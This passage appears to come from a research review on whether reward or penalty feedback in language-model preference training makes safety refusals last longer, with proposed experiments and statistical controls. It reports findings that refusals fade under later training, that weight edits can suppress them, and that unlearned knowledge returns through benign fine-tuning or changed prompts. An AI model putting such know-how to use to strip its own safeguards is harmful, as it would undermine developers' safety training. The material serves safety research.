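| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1%, 0.4% | 44.2%, 36.0% | 38.6%, 0.8% | 3.4%, 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2%, 17.2% | 35.3%, 62.4% | 36.6%, 24.0% | 18.8%, 32.0% |

Every model tested resisted attacks best when trained with ORPO, which also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than plain supervised training did. The penalties may not fully explain these results, because the training data also differed. The supervised runs used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 examples built from the safety prompts.

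Nguyen and colleagues wanted a safety method with three properties: refusal should depend on many parts of the network rather than a few fragile ones, steering a model towards safety should leave its other abilities intact, and small targeted edits should be able to correct its safety behaviour. No method provided all three. For example, ORPO refused too many harmless requests, and the reasoning method made responses slower to produce. On Llama, strengthening refusal by editing internal activations reduced accuracy on a knowledge test to zero, from 35.5% after supervised training and from 28.5% after ORPO. Refusals that depend on a few components might be easier to overwrite, but the experiment did not test this because the models received no later training.

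Other comparisons also show that preference training reduces needless refusals. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained on supervised examples to refuse in Hausa wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports that preference tuning was crucial for limiting needless refusals but less efficient than supervised training at making the model safer. The safety result seems to conflict with the ORPO results, but ORPO includes a supervised term, which may explain part of its success.

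A study of retention also needs to check that the model learned to refuse in the first place. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese-language model that refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, despite almost perfect accuracy on its DPO training pairs. Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates fall during DPO meant to raise them.

### Rewards and penalties in the later training

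The later training can also differ in how it uses rewards and penalties. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took models that had learned to refuse from supervised examples and trained them by DPO on ordinary human preferences between chat responses. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 points on average over three tests, or by 6.8 points if the last stage of pretraining had included safety data. The drop ranged from 1.6 points on AdvBench to 15.5 on a set of prompts designed to be close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The experiment does not show whether the drop came from raising the probability of preferred responses or from lowering the probability of rejected ones.

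Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, came closest to separating the two. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four objectives and measured how much general ability the model lost.

| Objective | Source of responses | Penalties | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Little |
| REINFORCE on correct answers only | Current model | No | Little |
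| SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO | Elsewhere | Yes | Much |
| Supervised training | Elsewhere | No | Much |

Forgetting depended mainly on whether the model learned from its own current responses, and little on whether training used penalties. This on-policy training moved the model less from its starting point. That distance, measured as KL divergence on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot, and a curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data, and found that refreshing the model's responses from time to time preserved most of the benefit.

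This is good evidence against another team's explanation that penalties in later training protect what a model learned earlier. It does not settle whether refusals first taught through penalties would last longer, because Shenfeld and colleagues varied the feedback in the later stage, not the earlier one. They also tested general skills such as common-sense reasoning and programming, which may fade differently from refusals.

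On-policy training can also preserve behaviour that developers don't want. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) began with models whose refusals the researchers had suppressed by editing the weights. Supervised training on a general dataset brought many of the refusals back, while RLHF left them suppressed. An estimated 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, so the models were trained directly on the missing behaviour. RLHF could reward refusals only when the models wrote them, which they now seldom did. The results are consistent with this explanation, although the RLHF run was also less than half as long.

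### Whether penalties erase or only suppress

A model may retain the knowledge or tendency that produced a response even after penalties have made that response improbable. In 2024, Lee and colleagues reported that DPO made GPT-2 less toxic by reducing the activity of a small number of "toxic" neurons, which the model bypassed but did not lose.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected the first half of this account. They trained four models by DPO, then set the toxic neurons in the original versions to their post-training activity levels, changing nothing else. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from slight shifts across the whole network. A little over half of these shifts reduced the toxic signal, and the others increased it.

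The evidence better supports the second half of the account. The neurons' output weights pointed in almost the same direction after DPO as before. Yang and colleagues also matched or exceeded DPO's effect by adjusting activity in the original model without training it. Such small changes suggest suppression but don't prove it, because many small changes could in principle remove an ability. None of these tests included training after DPO. DPO also rewards preferred responses, so the result can't be attributed to penalties alone.

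Unlearning with NPO comes closer to testing penalties alone, although *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that developers often combine it with ordinary training on material the model should keep.

Unlearned material often comes back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models tended to recover it after training on harmless data that did not contain it, so they must have kept some of it. The paper attributes the recovery mainly to similar sentence structure in the harmless data and the forgotten material. Hsiung and colleagues similarly found that refusals fade faster when later training data resemble the safety data, although the two teams measured similarity differently. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) lists several other teams with similar results, including one that restored some forgotten facts by training on others, and reports the same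 failure in image generators.

Supposedly forgotten knowledge sometimes returns without further training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered it by changing only the prompt. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) suggests that some neurons may learn to block the knowledge from appearing in responses while it remains in the model. NPO's objective puts little pressure on a model to erase the knowledge, because the penalty fades once the unwanted response is improbable, whether or not the information behind it is gone.

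Behaviour taught by positive updates leaves a similar trace. Huang and colleagues trained models on safe responses, reversed the training until safety was back at its original level, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models became safe again. The same happened with misaligned behaviour, which returned quickly after the researchers had trained it away. Both positive updates and penalties can therefore leave traces that a test of behaviour alone will miss.

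### The predictions one at a time

Only the last of the seven predictions about refusals has any direct support. No study contradicts the other six, mainly because no study meets the conditions they specify.

1. Refusals taught by reward should fade sooner than refusals taught by penalty when later training is on-policy and gives no feedback on safety. This is untested. The suppression that survived RLHF fits the reasoning behind it. But an edit to the weights had caused that suppression, not a penalty, and no group of models learned the same behaviour by reward.
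2. The difference should grow with the starting refusal rate. This is untested too. Mistral was safer than Vicuna after DPO and much less safe after later training, so a high starting rate does not protect a model in general. That later training supplied ready-made answers, however, and the prediction concerns a model that learns from its own.
3. Refusals taught by reward should fade gradually, and those taught by penalty suddenly and at varying times. No study has compared the two curves. In the November study, repeated runs ended within a few points of one another after both supervised training and DPO, but again the later data came from outside the model.
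4. More random sampling, or unpenalized compliance, should shorten the life of refusals taught by penalty. This is untested.
5. Later training that supplies compliant answers should reverse the order. This is untested as a comparison. Supplied examples did restore suppressed refusals where RLHF failed to, which supports the weaker claim that suppression offers little protection against training on ready-made examples.
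6. A grader's missed rewards should do more damage if α− is larger than α+. No retention study has varied the reliability of the grader. This is a serious gap, because only this prediction depends on which learning rate is larger.
7. Faded refusals and suppressed harmful answers should return in new contexts. The second half has partial support, since a change of prompt can bring back unlearned knowledge. For refusals, the evidence shows only that models relearn them faster than they first learned them. Whether a faded refusal returns in a new setting without retraining is unknown.

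## How to measure the asymmetry in preference training

None of the experiments so far has compared reward with penalty while matching both the number of responses and the size of the update. Three further experiments could do this. The first would measure the effect of a single update, the second would follow a whole training run, and the third would test how much of a behaviour survives later training. Researchers already use most of the techniques involved, but the asymmetry index, its computed baseline and several of the controls are new proposals.

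### Single updates

The experimenter saves a checkpoint and collects responses to many harmless prompts. They pair responses that have the same length and nearly the same log-probability under that checkpoint, then toss a coin to decide which response in each pair to reward and which to penalize. One copy of the checkpoint trains for one step on these labels, and a second copy trains for one step with every label reversed. Each response is therefore both rewarded and penalized from the same starting point.

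Matching the average log-probabilities of rewarded and penalized responses keeps either group from dominating the update. *ASymPO* shows that in a simple policy-gradient loss, the influence of penalized responses relative to rewarded ones depends on both their advantages and the ratio of their average negative log-probabilities per token. With equal advantages, penalized tokens with an average log-probability of −3 have three times the influence of rewarded tokens with an average of −1.

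The coin toss removes the link between feedback and difficulty. In *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026), prompts that the model got right less than 30% of the time produced a few very large positive updates, while those it got right more than 70% of the time produced a few very large negative ones. Comparing ordinary rewards with ordinary penalties therefore partly means comparing hard prompts with easy ones.

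Let d+ be the change in a response's log-probability after a reward, and d− the change after a penalty. The asymmetry index is

I = (|d+| − |d−|) / (|d+| + |d−|)

The index runs from −1, when only penalties have an effect, to +1, when only rewards do. An index of 0.2 means the reward's effect is 50% larger than the penalty's. In the three-output example, rewarding C changed its log-probability by +1.13 and penalizing it by −1.33, so the index is −0.20/2.46, or about −0.08. That model uses the same step size for rewards and penalties, so the softmax alone produces this asymmetry.

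The index also depends on the unit. The same two updates give an index of about +0.5 in probability and about −0.01 in log-odds (the logarithm of C's probability divided by everything else's). Similarly, the imbalance that Feng and colleagues found in DPO exists in probability but not in log-probability. Log-probability is the natural choice for the main result because the objectives are written in it, but a report should give the index in all three units.

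An observed index therefore needs a baseline, which is the value that the softmax would produce by itself. The logit update from the three-output example is enough to compute it. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes that update as one formula, in which a sample of token y with advantage A changes the logit of each token v to

z_v + ηA(1[v = y] − p_v)

where p_v is the token's probability and 1[v = y] equals 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. Applying the formula once with A = +1 and once with A = −1 gives the expected changes. The table shows the resulting baselines for the three outputs.

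| Target | Starting probability | Baseline with a step of 1 | Baseline with a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.020 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.020 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.008 |

The log-probability is a concave function of the logits, so equal and opposite changes to the logits lower it at least as much as they raise it. The baseline is therefore never positive. For small steps, it is approximately −ηV/(2S), where S is the sum of the squares of the terms 1[v = y] − p_v and V is the variance of those terms under the current probabilities. For C, S is 1.26 and V is 0.19, which gives −0.077η.

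For a real response, the experimenter can apply the formula at each token and add up the predicted changes. The experimenter chooses η, the step size in the logits, so that the predicted changes have the same average size as the observed ones, because η can't be determined from the optimizer's learning rate. Suppose a real model starts from the same three probabilities, and the changes are +0.90 and −1.50. Their average size is close to that in the example, so the baseline is again about −0.08. The observed index is −0.25, and the softmax doesn't explain the excess of −0.17.

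This baseline treats every token separately and ignores the other layers of the network. Repeating the experiment with half the step size helps account for these omissions. Under plain gradient descent, a very small reward and a very small penalty on the same response have equal and opposite effects in any smooth network, so any asymmetry caused by the network's curvature should roughly halve when the step size does. An asymmetry that stays the same size suggests that the cause is the optimizer or some form of clipping. A single update can show how quickly the asymmetry builds up at the step sizes developers use, and where the probability goes, but it cannot reveal a hidden learning rate for penalties.

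To see where the probability goes, the experimenter also measures paraphrases of each response and the model's most likely alternative. Ren and Sutherland measured rephrasings, a shuffled copy of each preferred response's words, and a random sequence of English words of the same length. The nonsense texts make it possible to detect a general fall in probability unrelated to meaning. Ren and Sutherland also found that training on one ChatGPT response strongly affected the probability of other ChatGPT responses, even when their meanings differed. The paraphrases should therefore come from several writers, so that the effects of shared style aren't mistaken for effects of shared meaning.

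The index can mislead for responses that have no label. B drops from 0.30 to 0.28 when C is rewarded and to 0.26 when C is penalized, but the sizes of these changes alone don't show that both are drops. The experimenter should report each change with its sign for paraphrases and alternatives.

Parts of this design have precedents. Deng and colleagues compared single updates with and without penalties, and Wang and colleagues checked their endpoint probing against actual one-step changes. This design adds the random labels and the reversed copy. The result counts against an asymmetry if the confidence interval for the excess index lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance. A margin of ±0.05 would allow one effect to be about 10% larger than the other.

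### Whole runs

Small inequalities can accumulate over thousands of updates, so the second experiment compares complete training runs with different weights on penalized samples. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of either correct or wrong responses by factors from 0.2 to 5 and found that the course of training depended mainly on the ratio of the two weights. The experiment therefore only needs to vary that ratio.

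Changing the ratio of the weights on the positive and negative parts of the gradient usually changes the size of the update too. Suppose the positive part is (−1, 0) and the negative part is (1, 1), so they sum to (0, 1), which has a length of 1. Doubling the weight on the negative part gives (1, 2), which has a length of 2.24. Wang and colleagues keep the sum of the two weights constant in their version of DPO, but with the same 2:1 ratio the length is still 1.49, because the two parts no longer cancel in the same proportion. Experimenters can keep the size fixed by rescaling each combined gradient to a common length.

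Runs with updates of equal length can still end up at different distances from the starting model, depending on how consistently the updates point in one direction. Researchers should therefore compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the starting model, rather than just at the same step number. This matters because Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts forgetting.

The weights also change the logits of responses that weren't sampled. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, but not after one side is reweighted. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows that if they add up to C instead, the logit of every possible response, sampled or not, shifts by −ηC times the response's probability. Suppose four different answers have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Halving the positive advantages changes the sum from 0 to −1. An unsampled response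 with a probability of 0.2 then gains 0.2η in its logit, regardless of its content.

If right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong answers −1, halving the weight on rewards changes these to +0.5 and −1, which is 0.75 times the old advantages minus 0.25. The change is therefore equivalent to a weaker balanced update plus a small penalty on everything the model wrote, right or wrong. To test whether the mistakes themselves matter, a control run can keep the balanced weights and add a small penalty on a second batch of ungraded answers. If this changes accuracy and variety as much as a larger weight on mistakes does, the model isn't learning anything specific from its mistakes.

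The experimenter can then fit α+ and α− to the record of each run. In the simplest version, the refusal rate p rises by α+(1 − p) after a reward for refusing and falls by α−p after a penalty for refusing. But an ordinary gradient learner with a single step size doesn't follow this rule. In the model that can only refuse or comply, either kind of feedback on a refusal changes the gap between the logits by 2η(1 − p), so for small steps p rises or falls by about 2ηp(1 − p)². Dividing this change by 1 − p gives the apparent α+, and dividing it by p gives the apparent α−, both shown here for η = 0.05.

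| Refusal rate | Apparent α+ | Apparent α− |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.009 | 0.001 |

A learner with no built-in asymmetry appears to learn nine times as fast from penalties as from rewards when it seldom refuses, and nine times as fast from rewards as from penalties when it usually refuses. Fitted learning rates are therefore unreliable unless the fitting method has been shown to recover known rates from simulated data.

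The experimenter first runs the recovery check that psychologists use, with as many checkpoints and as much noise in the simulated data as in the real run. The experimenter then simulates an ordinary gradient learner with one step size, gives it the same starting probabilities and feedback as the real run, and fits the same model to the results. The difference between the fitted α+ and α− is the baseline for judging the difference in the real run.

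*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* uses simulated learners in this way, and also detects a positivity bias without fitting learning rates. It measures how uncertain the decision to stay or switch remains after a win and after a loss. The counterpart in preference training would be the average change in the refusal rate, measured separately after batches that mostly reward refusals and after batches that mostly penalize them.

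The comparison should also include models with one fixed rate and with a rate that changes over time, as in the casino experiments by Simoens and colleagues. In their first experiment, the best two-rate model fit better than its single-rate counterpart by three standard errors of the difference, although α+ and α− were close on average. A better fit with two rates can therefore show that the rates differ within runs without showing that one is generally larger.

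The result counts against an asymmetry if models at the same distance from the starting model behave alike regardless of how heavily penalties were weighted. The fitted learning rates for positive and negative feedback should also differ no more than they do for the simulated learner, which uses one step size for both.

### Retention

The third experiment starts with three copies of a model that refuses some dangerous requests, perhaps 40%. One copy receives rewards for refusing, and another receives penalties for complying. Training stops for each copy when it refuses 90% of a held-out set of dangerous requests, which leaves room for the rate to rise or fall later. The third copy gets no safety training. All three then receive the same unrelated training, such as ordinary instructions with no dangerous requests.

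As in the study by Hsiung and colleagues, the benefit of safety training is the gap between a trained copy and the untrained one. The half-life is the number of later training steps needed to halve this gap. Suppose the trained copy starts at 90% and the untrained one at 40%, and after 500 steps they are at 70% and 45%. The gap has fallen from 50 points to 25, so the half-life is 500 steps. Tracking only the trained copy would miss the untrained copy's 5-point rise and put the loss at 20 points instead of 25.

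Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide the closest precedent in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They used four methods to train two models to resist hints in the prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B", and then fine-tuned them on harmless data. They measured relapse as the share of the improvement that disappeared, corrected for the original model's drift. They also wrote down their predictions before each experiment and reported those that failed. Their study lacks a pair of models that learned the same behaviour, one by reward and the other by penalty, which is needed to measure the asymmetry.

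Two copies of a model can refuse equally often but word their refusals differently. Zhang and colleagues found that even a fixed refusal with an explanation produced a gradient less than half as long as a stock refusal did, and that tailored answers produced a much shorter one still. If one copy learns a stock sentence and the other learns varied wording, a difference in half-life may therefore come from the wording alone. Training each copy on its own responses reduces this risk, but the experimenter should still check that the two copies' refusals are equally varied and equally probable under the original model, and that both copies have moved equally far from it.

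The experiment needs to be run both on fresh samples from the model (on-policy) and on fixed data. If every response is either a refusal or a compliant answer, rewarding all refusals produces the same average update on fresh samples as penalizing all compliant answers, so an on-policy comparison with large groups should find little difference. A difference could more easily appear on fixed data. The later training also needs two versions, one on the model's own responses and one on supplied answers, because the delta rule predicts opposite results for them.

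The retention experiment should also measure how often each copy refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, both before and throughout the later training. If one copy refuses more of these from the start, its refusals of dangerous requests may last longer simply because it refuses more of everything. In the extreme case, a model that refuses everything would have a perfect half-life. Gupta and colleagues encountered a similar problem when one of their trained models answered D to 54% of questions even without a hint. It seemed to resist hints towards the other letters, but much of that resistance was just its tendency to answer D.

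Their study suggests two further precautions. The first token of an answer disagreed with the full answer on up to a fifth of prompts, so a grader should read complete responses. Training placed the hint before the question, and when the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' hint-following. Testing refusals only in the format used for training could likewise miss much of how they change.

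To measure relearning, the experimenter gives all three copies the same safety training after the refusals have faded, and counts the steps each one needs to reach 90%. If the untrained copy needs 200 steps, the reward-trained copy needs 80 and the penalty-trained copy needs 120, then the earlier training reduced the number of steps by 60% with reward and 40% with penalty. Refusals can have a short half-life and still be relearned quickly, which would suggest that the later training suppressed them without erasing them.

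The result counts against an asymmetry if the ratio of the half-lives is within a range chosen in advance, such as 0.8 to 1.25, and the copies also have similar results for needless refusals and relearning. The two-arm comparison and the relearning test are proposals, but correcting for an untrained model is established practice.

### Training seeds as the unit of analysis

A training seed is a number that sets the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. Testing two trained models on 10,000 prompts compares those two models precisely, but it doesn't show whether another pair, trained the same way with different seeds, would differ similarly. The number of observations is therefore the number of independently trained models, however many prompts each one answers.

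Results from only a few training seeds can be very uncertain. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write code using a grader to which they had deliberately added errors, and tested it on 90 problems with 16 attempts each. With an error rate of 5%, the best score was 1.2 points lower than with a perfect grader. The difference was not significant (p = 0.36), but the comparison was of three seeds against four, and its 95% interval ran from −5.9 to +3.5 points. Plesner and colleagues warn that such a result does not show the two graders to be equivalent. Likewise, failing to find a significant difference between reward and penalty does not show that their effects are equal.

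About 17 seeds per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between seeds. About six would be enough for a difference twice as large. Each run by Plesner and colleagues took roughly 64 H100 chip-hours. At that rate, the two trained arms would need about 2,200 chip-hours with 17 seeds per arm and 770 with six, not counting any later training.

The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice of method. With a perfect grader, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.658 at its best checkpoint and 0.505 at its last. The experimenter should choose which checkpoint to compare before seeing the results, because picking each run's best one favours unstable methods and runs that were tested more often.

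### Length and the source of responses

In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, positive-only training made responses shorter, and negative-only training made them longer. Responses that match in length at the start of a run may therefore differ greatly by the middle. Suppose rewarded responses have 300 tokens and penalized ones have 600, and each token's log-probability rises by 0.01 in the rewarded responses and falls by 0.01 in the penalized ones. The total changes are +3 and −6, so the index is −0.33, although the index per token is zero. The experimenter should report both the total and per-token indices and match the lengths again at each checkpoint.

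Off-policy data create a similar problem with log-probability, because each training pass over a fixed dataset makes its penalized responses less likely under the model. A comparison between on-policy rewards and off-policy penalties would therefore mix the effect of the feedback's sign with the effect of the responses' source. Rewarded and penalized responses should come from the same source, and the experimenter should record each response's log-probability just before every update.

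### Optimizers, clipping and the KL penalty

AdamW can make a penalty and a reward move a parameter in the same direction. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares its update rule with that of plain gradient descent. Gradient descent subtracts ηg from the parameter, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. AdamW subtracts roughly ηm/√v, where m and v are running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Suppose m is 0.5 and each new gradient counts for a tenth of the average. A gradient of +1 makes m 0.55, and a gradient of −1 makes it 0.35. Both values are positive, so AdamW lowers the parameter either way, because the gradients from earlier batches outweigh the new one.

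In the single-update experiment, a third copy of the checkpoint can take a step with no new gradient. Its m would be 0.45, and subtracting its movement from the other two copies' movements leaves effects of about +0.10 and −0.10. For whole runs, the best control is repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent. This is practical because Mukherjee and colleagues found that the method matched AdamW in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B averaged 55.8% on six mathematics and science tests with plain gradient descent and 55.6% with AdamW, although plain gradient descent needed a much larger learning rate.

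The two optimizers may still differ in retention. In that experiment, plain gradient descent left 99.99% of Qwen3-8B's parameters unchanged, compared with 91.3% for AdamW, and later training might overwrite their changes at different speeds. Plain gradient descent also usually works poorly in supervised training of large models, so it may not suit the later stage of a retention experiment. A result that appears only with AdamW would be due to the optimizer, but it would still be important because most developers use AdamW.

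Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit, which is a different operation from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. Wang and colleagues used a limit of 1. If a batch of rewards has a gradient of length 0.8 and a batch of penalties has one of length 4, clipping at 1 leaves the first unchanged and cuts the second to 1. The penalty gradient was five times as long as the reward gradient before clipping, but is only 1.25 times as long afterward. The experimenter should record the lengths before clipping and repeat some runs without clipping.

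Gradient clipping may affect retention less than it affects learning. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of models that learn from a stronger model, clipping changed training stability and final performance, but not how much the models forgot. The paper suggests that AdamW already limits how much unusually large gradients change the parameters. This explanation would not apply to plain gradient descent.

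The KL penalty can also act unequally on good and bad answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives its effect when there are several answers of each kind. If ℓ is the log-odds of giving a bad answer, the KL penalty changes ℓ at the rate

−β(ℓ − ℓ_ref + D_bad − D_good)

where ℓ_ref is the value under the reference model. D_bad measures how far the relative probabilities of the bad answers have moved from the reference, and D_good does the same for the good ones. Suppose β is 0.1, ℓ is still at its reference value, D_bad is 0.5 and D_good is 0.1. The rate is then −0.04, so the KL penalty itself makes bad answers rarer. An experimenter could easily credit this effect to the penalties on bad answers.

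PPO's limits add to the problem because once a response passes its limit, it contributes nothing to the reward gradient, but the KL gradient is unchanged (*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, 2026). With limits of 0.8 and 1.28, the KL penalty begins to act alone at different distances for rewarded and penalized responses. The simplest solution is to leave out the KL penalty, as Plesner and colleagues did, and match the models' distances from the starting model after training.

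### Unequal label noise

A grader can misjudge good responses more often than bad ones, or the reverse. Suppose it grades 50 good and 50 bad responses, wrongly rejecting 20% of the good ones and wrongly accepting 5% of the bad ones. On average, it rewards 40 good and 2.5 bad responses, so 94% of the rewards are correct. It penalizes 47.5 bad and 10 good responses, so 83% of the penalties are correct. Penalties would then seem less effective than rewards even if the model learned equally well from both.

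The obvious control is to add errors deliberately, first mostly turning passes into fails and then mostly turning fails into passes, but the result depends on how the errors are added. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, applying each error to all the answers to a problem at once. For each problem, they drew at random whether to turn every pass into a fail and, separately, whether to turn every fail into a pass. If only one of these errors occurs, all the answers get the same grade and GRPO learns nothing about correctness from that problem. If both occur, the advantages reverse. With error rates of 30% and 5%, the advantages stay intact 66.5% of the time, vanish 32% of the time and reverse 1.5% of the time, whichever rate applies to which error.

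In the design used by Plesner and colleagues, swapping the rates of false rejection and false acceptance does not change the expected training signal, and they acknowledge that the design cannot separate the two kinds of error. In single runs, the best scores were 0.900 with 30% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and 0.905 with the rates reversed. An experimenter should instead start from labels that a program can check and change the labels of individual responses. To isolate the effect of the feedback's sign, the experimenter should make the share of rewards that are wrong equal to the share of penalties that are wrong. Unless good and bad responses are equally common, this requires a different error rate for each, and the rates must be adjusted as the model improves.
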